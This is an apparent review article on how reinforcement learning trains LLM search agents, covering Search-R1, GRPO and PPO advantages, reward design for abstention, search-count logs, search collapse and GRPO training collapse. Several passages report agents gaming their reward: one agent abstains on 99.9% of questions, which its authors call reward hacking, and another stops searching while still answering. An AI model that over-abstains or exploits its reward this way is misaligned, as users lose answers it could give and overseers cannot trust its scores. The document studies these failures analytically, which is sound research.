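# What reinforcement learning teaches search agents: searching, cross-checking and admitting missing evidence

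## How search agents are trained and how their searching is measured

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by sending queries to a search engine and reading the results, repeating this until it gives an answer. An older technique, retrieval-augmented generation, typically runs one search based on the question and gives the results to the model. One search is often not enough. If a question asks where the singer behind a certain perfume was born, the agent has to identify the singer before it can look up her birthplace.

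Since 2025, researchers have trained many search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a short program compares its final answer with a reference answer, and the training algorithm makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest version uses no demonstrations of good searches and doesn't grade individual queries. Scores rise under this training, but it is less clear what the model has learned, because it can earn the same score by finding the evidence, recalling the fact from its weights (its parametric knowledge) or guessing correctly.

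### The search loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method that many later studies copy or use as a baseline. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that picks the next action given everything so far. One complete attempt at a question is called a rollout.

In Search-R1, the model first writes some reasoning, then a query between two markers. When it writes the closing marker, the surrounding software stops it, sends the query to the retriever (the component that ranks passages for a query) and pastes the three best passages into the text. The model then continues from there, and may search again or end the rollout by writing an answer between a different pair of markers. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line about rethinking the action. Each of these moves counts as one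 action, and the default limit is four.

A turn is one cycle of reasoning, acting and reading, and the turn budget is the maximum number of turns. A search call is one query sent to the search engine. Some later systems accept a list of queries, so a single turn can include several search calls.

Jin and colleagues print a rollout in which the agent is asked for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born. The agent searches for the perfume and learns that it is Britney Spears's. It searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that names McComb, Mississippi. It then searches for McComb's location and answers correctly. A model that they trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine identifies the singer as Beyoncé and answers Houston.

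### Why the retrieved text is masked

A rollout contains the reasoning, queries and answer that the model wrote, along with passages retrieved from the corpus. The training update raises or lowers the probability of individual tokens in the rollout. Applying it to the passages would train the model to predict encyclopedia text it didn't write. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, which keeps them in the model's input but excludes them from the loss, the quantity that the update minimises.

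The mask raised the average score over seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431 on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The three-billion-parameter version gained less, going from 0.262 to 0.303.

### Exact match and token F1

Those scores are exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. A program first normalises both answers, so capitals, punctuation and articles make no difference. Search-R1 uses exact match as its only reward.

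Token F1 gives an answer partial credit for sharing words with the reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the harmonic mean of word precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and word recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). If a question has several acceptable answers, the highest score counts.

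Exact match gives no credit to a good answer that contains an extra word, while F1 gives partial credit to some wrong answers. If the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" has precision 1 and recall 1/2, so it scores 2/3 on F1 and 0 on exact match. "McComb, Mississippi, USA" is correct, but it scores 0.8 on F1 and 0 on exact match. "Jackson, Mississippi" names the wrong city but still scores 0.5 on F1 because the state is right.

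Both are outcome rewards, since they depend only on the final answer. Some methods add a process reward, which scores individual steps within the rollout. The choice of reward affects how the agent searches.

### PPO and GRPO

Training algorithms compare each reward with a baseline before updating the model, because a correct answer to a hard question carries much more information than a correct answer to one the model always gets right. The result, called the advantage, is positive if the rollout did better than expected and negative if it did worse. It sets the direction and size of the update.

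Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward from the text so far. The critic is typically as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it, which by Jayadas and colleagues' account roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same question and scores each against the others:

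Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both algorithms also clip the update, which removes the incentive to move a probability far from its old value in a single update. Search-R1 also penalizes the policy for drifting from the initial model.

Suppose that G is five and that one rollout answers correctly, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. With four correct rollouts out of five the picture flips: +0.5 for each success, −2 for the one failure. (These figures divide by G when computing the variance. Dividing by G − 1 gives about +1.79 and −0.45 in the first case; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, notes that the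 estimate depends on this convention.)

If all five rollouts fail, or all five succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group about how to answer. In practice, a small constant in the denominator of the advantage prevents a division of zero by zero. Such groups are common on hard tasks. A model that gets a question right one time in twenty will fail all five attempts about 77% of the time. Token F1 can still give five wrong answers different rewards if some overlap with the reference more than others, which is one reason to prefer it for weak models.

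The formula's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With an outcome reward, the formula also gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless search in a successful rollout as much as the search that found the answer, and it discourages a good query in a failed rollout along with everything else the model wrote. It can distinguish the useful queries only over many rollouts.

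Jin and colleagues found that GRPO improved faster than PPO but could collapse late in training, while PPO stayed stable. PPO scored higher on the 7B base model (0.431 to 0.350), but GRPO scored slightly higher on the instruction-tuned version (0.396 to 0.385).

### The usual corpus and the seven question sets

Most academic search agents search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into about 21 million passages, rather than the live web. They usually use one of two kinds of retriever. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. E5, which Search-R1 uses, turns the query and the passages into vectors and ranks by similarity, so it can match a paraphrase.

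Seven question sets recur in these studies. Jin and colleagues trained on two of them, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, and tested on all seven. The table gives their exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B answering directly, without searching or extra training, and after Search-R1 training with PPO. The number of facts to link follows Jayadas and colleagues.

| Question set | Facts to link | Direct answer | Search-R1 |
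|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 1 | 0.134 | 0.480 |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 0.408 | 0.638 |
| PopQA | 1 | 0.140 | 0.457 |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 0.183 | 0.433 |
| Bamboogle | 2 | 0.120 | 0.432 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2 to 4 | 0.250 | 0.382 |
| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | 0.031 | 0.196 |

The last four sets contain multi-hop questions, which are meant to require linking facts from two or more documents. MuSiQue's questions combine connected single-hop questions so that no step can be skipped, according to *ARBOR* (2026), whereas questions from earlier sets can often be answered with only part of the evidence. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so one answer changes the score by 0.8 percentage points.

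Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that the corpus lacks 295,331 of the supporting documents that annotators had marked for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for some time. In their sample of 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had marked evidence that no query could retrieve. An agent that earns a reward on one of these questions has probably recalled or guessed the answer.

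### BrowseComp-style questions

BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions for agents that browse the web, requires a different kind of searching. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's annotators started from a known fact and added conditions until only that fact satisfied them all. They checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and they made a question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. The answers are short and easy to check, but the questions share few words with the pages that contain them. An agent has to reword its queries repeatedly and, as *FALCA* (2026) describes, eliminate candidates that meet only some of the conditions.

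*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turned 830 of these questions into a controlled test with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Each question has 6.1 evidence documents on average. Given the whole question as a single query, BM25 returned 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results, and a strong vector-based retriever returned 14.5%. With BM25 as the search tool, a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent, whose search habits are enough for two-hop Wikipedia questions, answered only 3.86% of the questions correctly. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, answered 55.9% correctly with the same tool.

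### Measures of searching behaviour

The simplest measure is the number of search calls per question. In Chen and colleagues' BM25 test, the Search-R1 agent averaged 1.78 calls and GPT-5 averaged 23.23. Researchers also track this number during training, where Jin and colleagues saw it rise. A high count can mean that the agent is persistent or that it is stuck and repeating itself. The count also depends on the retriever: GPT-5's average fell to 21.74 when Chen and colleagues gave it a better one. It also doesn't distinguish looking for an answer from checking a guess. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared, for several large commercial and open models working on BrowseComp-Plus. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that appeared in the model's own reasoning before it appeared in any search result.

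*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) measures diversity by the number of unique queries, which excludes exact repeats. But a query that differs from an earlier one by a single word still counts as unique, even if the retriever returns the same three passages.

The overlap rate deals with that by measuring the share of retrieved documents that earlier queries had already returned. Zhao and colleagues replayed rollouts from trained agents, stopping at each search to give the untrained model the same history and ask it for the next query. They then compared the results of the two queries. This isolates query writing from the earlier steps, but it puts the untrained model in situations it might never have reached by itself. A low overlap rate also does not prove that an agent searches well, since an agent that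 keeps retrieving new but irrelevant pages will have one too.

Evidence recall is the share of the needed documents that the agent retrieved. Chen and colleagues compute it over all the searches in a rollout, while Zhao and colleagues compute it for each query, so their figures are not directly comparable. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) uses a stricter variant called reach, which is the share of rollouts that retrieved the primary evidence, the passage that establishes the answer. Of these measures, recall comes closest to what one would want from a search agent, but it depends on the annotators' list, so it gives no credit for an unlisted page that states the same fact. It also doesn't measure whether the agent used the documents it retrieved. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s analysis, when a search returned a document supporting the answer, the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer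 within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The last measure is the abstention rate, the share of questions the agent declines to answer because the evidence is insufficient. Yang and colleagues measure it after deleting the primary evidence from the corpus, so that declining is the right response. An agent that declined every question would score perfectly on this test, so the rate needs to be read alongside a figure from the same questions with the evidence intact. Search-R1's standard prompt never mentions declining as an option, and a low abstention rate under such a prompt may reflect the instructions as much as the training.

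### When a behaviour counts as emergent

Papers on search agents often describe a behaviour as emergent. The word is useful if it means the behaviour increases during training even though it was not directly rewarded, requested in the prompt or shown in the example rollouts.

By this standard, the rise in search calls under Search-R1 qualifies, with a reservation. The reward has no term for searching, and there were no example rollouts. Jin and colleagues deliberately left out any demand to search or reflect, but the prompt does include the line "You can search as many times as you want", which permits searching and perhaps encourages it. The reasoning between searches does not qualify, because the prompt requires it. Longer searching would not qualify under a method that rewards the agent for each informative turn. Cross-checking would not qualify in an agent that, like Yang and colleagues'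 agent, had a cold start (supervised training on example rollouts before reinforcement learning) that included examples of cross-checking.

Jayadas and colleagues trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model whose rollouts became shorter and included fewer searches, although the reward had no term for length. They suspect the cause was the cap of 8,192 tokens. A rollout that hits the cap scores zero because it never reaches an answer, so the cap effectively penalises length. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not rule out that the starting model already tended to produce short rollouts.

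Single rollouts are weak evidence of any such behaviour. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search in the perfume example, about McComb, as the agent verifying its own conclusion. But just before that search, the model writes that it needs to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is in, so it may have overlooked the answer it already had. Showing that training produced a habit of checking would require defining checking in advance, counting it over many rollouts, and comparing that count with the model's count before training.

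Researchers have used six methods to study what reinforcement learning teaches search agents. Theoretical analyses identify which behaviour a reward favours, whether or not a real model learns it. Training logs show when a behaviour increases, and analyses of the queries show whether extra searches look for anything new. Some researchers plant false claims in the corpus or delete evidence from it to see how the agent reacts. Controlled comparisons change one part of the training at a time and come closest to establishing causes. Tests with other retrievers and questions show whether the behaviour persists outside the setting in which the agent learned it.

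## What the reward pays for, in theory

We can calculate which behaviour earns the highest average reward before looking at any trained agent. The calculation assumes an ideal agent that knows its own chance p of being right and always chooses the option with the highest average reward. Real agents fall short of this ideal, but the calculation shows which behaviour the reward should push them towards.

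### Guessing and abstaining

Under exact match, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, because it never matches the reference answer. If an agent's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero, so an agent that is only 2% sure of a name still maximizes its expected reward by giving it.

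To make abstaining worthwhile, the reward has to distinguish it from a mistake. A common design gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ (lambda) is the price of a mistake. The expected reward of answering is then

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 1/3. An agent that is 40% sure should answer, because its expected reward is +0.10, while one that is 30% sure should abstain, because answering has an expected reward of −0.05. With λ = 1, the threshold is 1/2. Yang and colleagues point out in their work on EchoSpec that setting λ to 0 brings back exact match, with a threshold of zero. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, where the agent should answer only if it is about 99% sure.

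A designer can also choose the threshold t first and set the penalty to λ = t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state both the threshold and the penalty, such as 9 points for t = 0.9. (Its penalty of 2 for t = 0.75 seems to be a slip, since the formula gives 3.) An agent that follows the rule and estimates p correctly will be right on at least a share t of the questions it answers, because its chance of being right exceeds t on each one.

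Some researchers instead give wrong answers a reward of 0 and abstention a small positive reward r. The effect is the same. Answering is better when p > r, so r = 0.5 has the same threshold as λ = 1.

The threshold can also depend on what the agent has retrieved. Yang and colleagues give a reward of only 0.25 for a right answer if the agent never retrieved the primary evidence. With their λ of 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/0.35, or 29%, before the agent retrieves that evidence and 0.1/1.1, or 9%, afterwards. They also add a bonus for retrieving the needed documents, which doesn't change the threshold because the agent gets it whether it answers or abstains.

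### How GRPO cancels the penalty

The threshold follows from the reward, but GRPO trains on advantages, and its division by the group's standard deviation can remove λ altogether. Take eight rollouts for one question, of which two abstain and six give wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.75λ, so the abstentions lie 0.75λ above the mean and the wrong answers 0.25λ below it. The standard deviation is about 0.433λ. The advantages are

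abstaining: 0.75λ / 0.433λ ≈ +1.73
answering wrongly: −0.25λ / 0.433λ ≈ −0.58

Since λ drops out, a penalty of 0.01 pushes the agent towards abstaining as strongly as a penalty of 9. If λ is 0, all eight rewards are equal, so nothing pushes the agent towards abstaining.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same happens in any group with only two distinct rewards, such as right and wrong answers without abstentions. The penalty keeps its influence only in groups that contain all three outcomes. In the paper's training runs, such groups were rare from the start and became rarer.

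The cancellation can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose that λ is 0.1, which puts the threshold at 9%, and that the agent is right 20% of the time when it answers, so it should answer. Two of the eight rollouts abstain, as before. In 26% of such groups all six answers are wrong, and each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73. In the other groups abstaining scores below the mean, but often only slightly. With one right answer among the six, for example, its advantage is −0.18. Averaged over all these groups, the advantage of abstaining is about +0.21, so training makes abstention more likely. If the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the average is −0.09 and the agent learns to answer.

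Two experiments with search agents fit this account. Yang and colleagues trained with λ = 0.1 and the usual division, and within 50 steps the agent was abstaining on 61–79% of questions that it could have answered from the corpus. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave abstention a reward of 0.05, which should make an agent answer whenever it is more than 5% sure. Trained without a cold start, their agent declined 99.9% of questions, compared with 1.7% when the reward for abstention was 0. They describe the collapse as reward hacking, meaning the agent exploits the reward without doing the task. They do not connect it with the division, although their method divides the outcome reward by its standard deviation within each group. After a cold start, the agent declined only 24% of questions with a reward of 0.2, perhaps because more groups then contained right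 answers.

He and colleagues tested the division directly, though on a model without a search engine. They stated a threshold in each prompt and set the penalty to match. With the division, the model abstained about equally often at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Without it, abstention rose from about 19% at a threshold of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9.

Without the division, a penalty of 9 can dominate the update, so He and colleagues scale down all the rewards for a high threshold by the same factor, which leaves the threshold unchanged. *TIAR* (2026) points out a side effect of adjusting the abstention reward for each question. A higher reward for abstaining raises the group's mean reward, which lowers the advantage of right answers in the same group.

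### When another search pays

An exact-match reward does not penalize searching. If nothing limited the length of a rollout, an ideal agent would keep searching as long as another result might improve its answer. In practice, the turn budget and the token cap indirectly penalize long rollouts, since an unfinished rollout scores 0.

Let p be the chance of being right if the agent answers now, p′ the chance after one more search, and f the risk that the extra search keeps the rollout from finishing. Stopping is worth p and searching is worth (1 − f)p′. Another search pays only if

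(1 − f)p′ > p, or equivalently f < 1 − p/p′

Suppose a search would raise the agent's confidence from 0.40 to 0.50 but carries a 25% risk of not finishing. Searching is worth 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375, less than the 0.40 from answering at once, so the agent should stop, even though the search would probably have helped. If the risk were below 20%, it should continue.

Each successive search tends to gain less. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, took a trained Search-R1 agent's rollouts on 200 HotpotQA questions and, at each stage, obtained an answer from the passages the agent had retrieved. The last column of the table applies the rule above to Luo's averages.

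| Searches allowed | Exact match | Gain from the last search | Largest risk worth taking for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | – | – |
| 1 | 34.0% | 15.5 points | 46% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 9.0 points | 21% |
| 3 | 46.0% | 3.0 points | 7% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 1.0 point | 2% |

On average, then, even a small risk of running out of room makes the fourth search not worth making, though individual questions differ a lot. More information never hurts an ideal agent, but on ten of Luo's questions the agent's final answer was wrong even though the passages had supported a right answer at an earlier stage.

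An agent can also search to check an answer it already has. Exact match rewards such a check only when it might lead to a different answer, whereas a penalty on mistakes also rewards a check that might show the agent it doesn't know the answer. Suppose the agent is 50% sure of an answer, and a check would leave it either 90% or 10% sure, with equal probability. Under exact match, the check is worth nothing if the agent has no better candidate to switch to, because it will give the same answer either way and be right half the time. With λ = 1 and the option to abstain, answering without the check has an expected reward of 0. After the check, the agent answers if it is 90% sure, for an expected reward of 0.8, and otherwise abstains for 0, so the check is worth 0.4 on average.

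### A proof that a final reward can teach searching

These calculations describe the best policy, and training need not find it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it does in one simplified setting. (They are a different group from the EchoSpec researchers.)

The agent explores a hidden tree in which every node either has k children or is a leaf, and one leaf is the goal. It starts at the root. At each step it sees which node it is at and whether that node is a junction, a wrong leaf or the goal. It then moves down to a chosen child or back up to the parent. An illegal move ends the episode, and repeating a move from the same node counts as illegal. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

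Depth-first search is a good way to solve this task. It follows one branch to its end, backs up to the last junction with an untried branch and continues from there. Yang, Huang and colleagues first show that a very small transformer can carry out this search with two attention heads, the components that look up earlier parts of the history. One head finds the moves already tried at the current node and makes them less likely. The other makes the agent go up from a wrong leaf and makes it less likely to leave a junction before all its branches have been tried. Once they have been, the first head suppresses all the downward moves, and going up becomes the most likely move.

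They then prove that policy-gradient training, starting with every trainable weight at zero, finds this solution in two stages. The first stage trains on trees of depth 1 and brings the success rate on them close to 100%. The agent still fails on deeper trees, where its success rate shrinks by roughly a factor of k with each added level. The only junction in a tree of depth 1 is the root, so the agent has had no chance to learn to leave an exhausted junction. The agent learns this in the second stage, on trees of depth 2, and then almost always succeeds on trees of any depth up to a limit fixed in advance, wherever the goal is.

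The proof relies on strong assumptions. The model is a simplified transformer whose inputs have perfectly distinct representations, and k is large. Each update follows the exact average gradient, with no sampling noise, and most of the weights stay frozen during the second stage. In simulations with k = 3 and sampled rollouts, training gave similar results on trees up to depth 4.

Exact match does not discount the reward for each step, so every policy that always finds the goal earns the same reward, however long it takes. If some branches are more likely than others to lead to the goal, a slight discount per step would give the highest expected reward to the policy that tries the most likely branches first.

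The proof shows that a reward at the end can teach a model to remember its failures and back out of dead ends, without examples of good searching. Web research resembles the tree task only loosely. Web pages aren't labeled as the goal, so a search agent has to judge whether it has found the answer. It writes its own queries instead of choosing among k moves, and repeating a query doesn't end the rollout. In the tree task, the goal always exists and the agent can't answer early or abstain, so the proof doesn't cover cross-checking or admitting that evidence is missing.

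### What to expect from real agents

An exact-match reward should nearly eliminate abstention, even on questions whose evidence is missing, and abstention does fall sharply in experiments that delete the evidence. The number of searches should rise during training while extra searches still improve the answer, then level off once the gain no longer outweighs the risk of being cut off. Agents should search more on questions that need more facts and less under tight caps. Cross-checking should remain rare if the first passage that states an answer is usually right, because a check will seldom change the answer. Adding a penalty for mistakes should bring back some abstention, but under standard GRPO the amount of abstention will depend only weakly on the size of the penalty.

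The theory above describes the average direction of training, but actual updates come from small groups of rollouts, which give a weak signal on hard questions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that for a question the model gets right 5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts yields on average about half the update that a very large group would. It takes 69 rollouts to reach 95% of the large-group update.

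Training can also reinforce only behavior that the model already produces at least occasionally. If it abstains in 1% of rollouts, a group of eight contains an abstention about 8% of the time, and the other 92% of groups provide no evidence that abstaining beats a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues gave their EchoSpec agent a cold start for this reason, because the untrained models rarely kept searching after a false claim appeared in their first results.

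Finally, real agents may not act on their own estimates of p. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant paragraphs. On a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the agents how likely they were to succeed by answering now or by continuing. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model without search training, rated answering now as the better choice at 595 points but answered at only 32 of them. The prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions. When told of it, the smaller models mostly waited until the last action to answer. A Search-R1 agent, also tested in the study, largely failed to stop when its results were useless.

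## What training logs show about the number of searches

Many papers plot the average number of search calls over the course of training. This is the simplest way to check the theory that the number should rise and then level off. Some agents search more as training goes on, others search less, and a few stop searching altogether while still giving answers.

### Agents that search more

Jin and colleagues logged a 7B Search-R1 agent during PPO training. For about the first 100 steps (a step is one round of collecting rollouts and updating the model), its rollouts became much shorter and the reward rose only slightly. They attribute this to the base model dropping its filler words. After that, the reward, the number of search calls and the length of the rollouts all rose. The increase in length adds little evidence beyond the number of search calls, because each search adds passages to the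 rollout.

*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model on the live web without a cold start. The reward was token F1, or −1 for a badly formatted rollout, with no reward for searching itself. The agent could make up to ten tool calls, each a web search or a request to read pages. The average number of calls rose during training, however many hops the question required. On four-hop questions it was still rising after step 34, by which point it had levelled off on questions with fewer hops. The run had few steps, but each used 4,096 rollouts.

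The theory predicts this pattern, though the choice of training questions probably strengthened it. Zheng and colleagues had removed every question that the untrained model answered correctly without searching in any of ten attempts, so the model could seldom get a reward by answering from memory.

Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Pangu DeepDiver*, trained two 7B models, Qwen2.5 and Huawei's Pangu, with a real search engine and mostly Chinese questions. They call the result search intensity scaling, meaning that the agent searches more when a question requires it. The table gives the average number of search rounds and the accuracy on their 275 test questions. Each round can contain up to five queries.

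| Stage | Qwen: rounds | Qwen: accuracy | Pangu: rounds | Pangu: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 2.24 | 17.0% | 3.80 | 20.4% |
| After the cold start | 1.85 | 27.9% | 1.84 | 30.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.51 | 37.6% | 2.89 | 38.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised the number of rounds by about a third for Qwen and by more than half for Pangu. (The paper's text gives Qwen's starting point as 1.75, but the results table lists that figure for a separate model that only imitated DeepSeek-R1.) Compared with the untrained models, however, Qwen gained only 0.27 rounds and Pangu lost 0.91. The cold start had reduced searching, and reinforcement learning fully reversed that drop for Qwen but only partly for Pangu.

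Shi and colleagues also rewarded searching. If every rollout that solved a question had searched, those rollouts earned an extra reward of 1. Under the standard set out earlier, growth in searching that is directly rewarded isn't emergent. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel most of this bonus, much as it cancels a penalty for mistakes, because every successful rollout in such a group receives it. The bonus can then matter only through its size relative to other parts of the reward, such as the one for correct formatting. Most of the growth probably came from the ordinary reward for right answers.

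The evidence that the agent adapts to difficulty is weaker than the name suggests. The Qwen agent averaged 2.34 search rounds on the easier test questions and 2.60 on the harder ones. DeepSeek-R1, which Shi and colleagues only prompted, went from 1.30 to 1.58, and the model that imitated it went from 1.62 to 1.83. The three increases are similar, so reinforcement learning seems to have raised the number of rounds on easier and harder questions alike.

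The number of tool calls can also grow unevenly. In *SciLENS*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026; not the DeepResearcher group) trained a 30B agent to answer questions from a local collection of 12 million academic records. After a cold start on about 20,000 example rollouts, the agent began reinforcement learning at about 48 tool calls per rollout. During the 1,200 training steps, the count dipped briefly, climbed to a peak near 58 and settled at about 53, while the reward rose steadily.

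The paper interprets the three phases as pruning redundant calls, exploring and then refining. That may be right, but the curve counts calls to all twelve of the agent's tools, including some that trace citations or draw charts. On two test sets, retrieval made up 86% and 61% of the trained agent's calls. At those rates, between 7 and 21 of 53 calls would not be retrieval. That is more than the net growth of five calls, so the growth could have come entirely from tools other than search. The reward also scored planning and the use of evidence, so the curve doesn't show what a reward for the final answer alone would have produced.

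### Agents that search less

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent trained in two supervised stages and then with reinforcement learning, during which its rollouts became steadily shorter while its reward rose. On the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, the average number of tool calls it made to reach a correct answer fell from 28.1 to 24.0 in one language and from 40.0 to 37.1 in the other. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points in English and 2.2 in Chinese, and the agent finished more questions within its limits on calls and context.

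An agent that often runs out of room can earn more reward by searching less, so this decline fits the theory as well as Search-R1's growth does. However, the averages cover only correct answers, and the agent answered a different set of questions correctly after training, which could explain part of the drop. The 0.8-billion-parameter model trained by Jayadas and colleagues also searched less after training, possibly because of its token cap.

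Whether the number of searches rises or falls during training depends heavily on where the agent starts. *PRIOR* (2026) applied one reinforcement learning recipe to three versions of a model that had learned different tool-calling habits in supervised training. In the version that started with the fewest calls, the share of rollouts using a tool rose to about 75%, and those rollouts averaged a steady 1.1 calls. In the middle version, calls per tool-using rollout fell from about 2.4 to 1.6. The version that started with about four calls ended up fluctuating between 2.3 and 3.5. All three reached roughly the same training accuracy. One of these logs alone is therefore not enough to tell whether reinforcement learning generally encourages or discourages tool use.

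Some rewards explicitly encourage agents to make fewer tool calls. *CARE-PO* (2026) gives each task a reference budget of tool calls and adjusts the reward by an efficiency factor. The number of calls fell early in training and then stayed well above zero. In the last fifth of training, only 0.28% of the 27B agent's rollouts had no calls, compared with 2.22% for the 4B agent. The agents also learned to make more calls on tasks with larger budgets. The 27B agent averaged 2.57 calls on tasks with a budget of three and about 3.5 on tasks with a budget of four or five, a difference that was absent in the first fifth of training.

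### When searching disappears

Rewarding an agent for making fewer tool calls can reduce them too far. *CARE-PO* compares its method with OTC-PO, an earlier one that also favours fewer calls. Over 1,000 training steps at 27B, the OTC-PO agent stopped calling tools entirely, and its success rate fell too. This is search collapse, in which an agent stops searching during training but continues to answer.

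It can also happen when the reward doesn't favour fewer searches. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one 4B model plays three roles. A Leader divides the question into subtasks, Searchers query the retriever and write reports, and an Answerer answers from the reports the Leader selects. In one variant, the Searchers learned only from whether the final answer was an exact match. The table follows that variant on 1,000 development questions.

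| Training step | Attempts without a search | Attempts with a final answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the system went from almost always searching to never searching, and began to finish nearly every question. It did not search once in 20,000 test attempts after step 500. Of those attempts, 99.5% still contained subtasks and reports, so the Searchers were writing reports without retrieving anything. The variant averaged 17.8% over the seven usual question sets, below the 28.6% that the same system scored before training.

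The unfinished attempts may explain why this could happen. At step 300 half of the attempts produced no answer and scored zero, but about 52% of the rest were right (26.0 out of 49.9). At step 400 almost all attempts finished, but only 22% were right. If the accuracy of finished attempts had stayed at 52%, searching would have scored higher than answering from memory only while at least 42% of the searching attempts finished. The share that finished had dropped from 79% to 50% in the previous 100 steps, and at that rate it would have fallen below 42% within another 30. The log has no entries between steps 300 and 400, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the collapse was a response to the reward as well as a failure of training.

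Sun and colleagues had even kept a small bonus for searching, worth up to a tenth of the Leader's reward. But the bonus went to the Leader, and the Searchers wrote the queries. Such a bonus also can't restore searching once it has stopped completely, because no attempt earns the bonus.

The Searchers kept searching when they learned from a teacher model instead of the outcome reward. The teacher had already learned to search in a simpler system, and it scored the Searchers' text token by token. This version averaged 5.39 searches per question and scored 38.7%. A version that gave the Searchers no direct training scored 29.8%, so in this system, training them on the outcome reward was worse than not training them directly. Sun and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show which of their training choices caused the collapse, and they report only one such run.

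### Why GRPO training breaks down

In other runs, the model keeps searching while its language breaks down. The late drop in reward that Jin and colleagues saw under GRPO, but not under PPO, has become a familiar problem. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained Search-R1 with GRPO in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*. The 7B model collapsed at step 58 of 205, and a 3B Llama model at step 40. The output first turned into a mixture of letters and stray symbols, and later into a single repeated word.

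Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, attribute the breakdown to what they call lazy likelihood displacement, in which the probability of correct rollouts stagnates or falls when updates should raise it. In their training run on Natural Questions, this probability barely moved at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward rose throughout. Then the probability dropped sharply, the updates grew enormous and training collapsed. The frequency of valid searches stayed nearly constant as the model's outputs became more random, so a log of search calls would not have shown the coming collapse.

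The explanation depends on how similar the good and bad rollouts are. When two rollouts open with the same sensible query and only one answers correctly, GRPO raises the query's probability in the successful one and lowers it in the other. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so these changes would cancel if all the rollouts opened with identical text. They may not cancel when the texts are merely similar, because the update is larger for tokens to which the model assigned low probability. A large update against an improbable wrong rollout also lowers the probability of correct rollouts that the model represents in a similar way.

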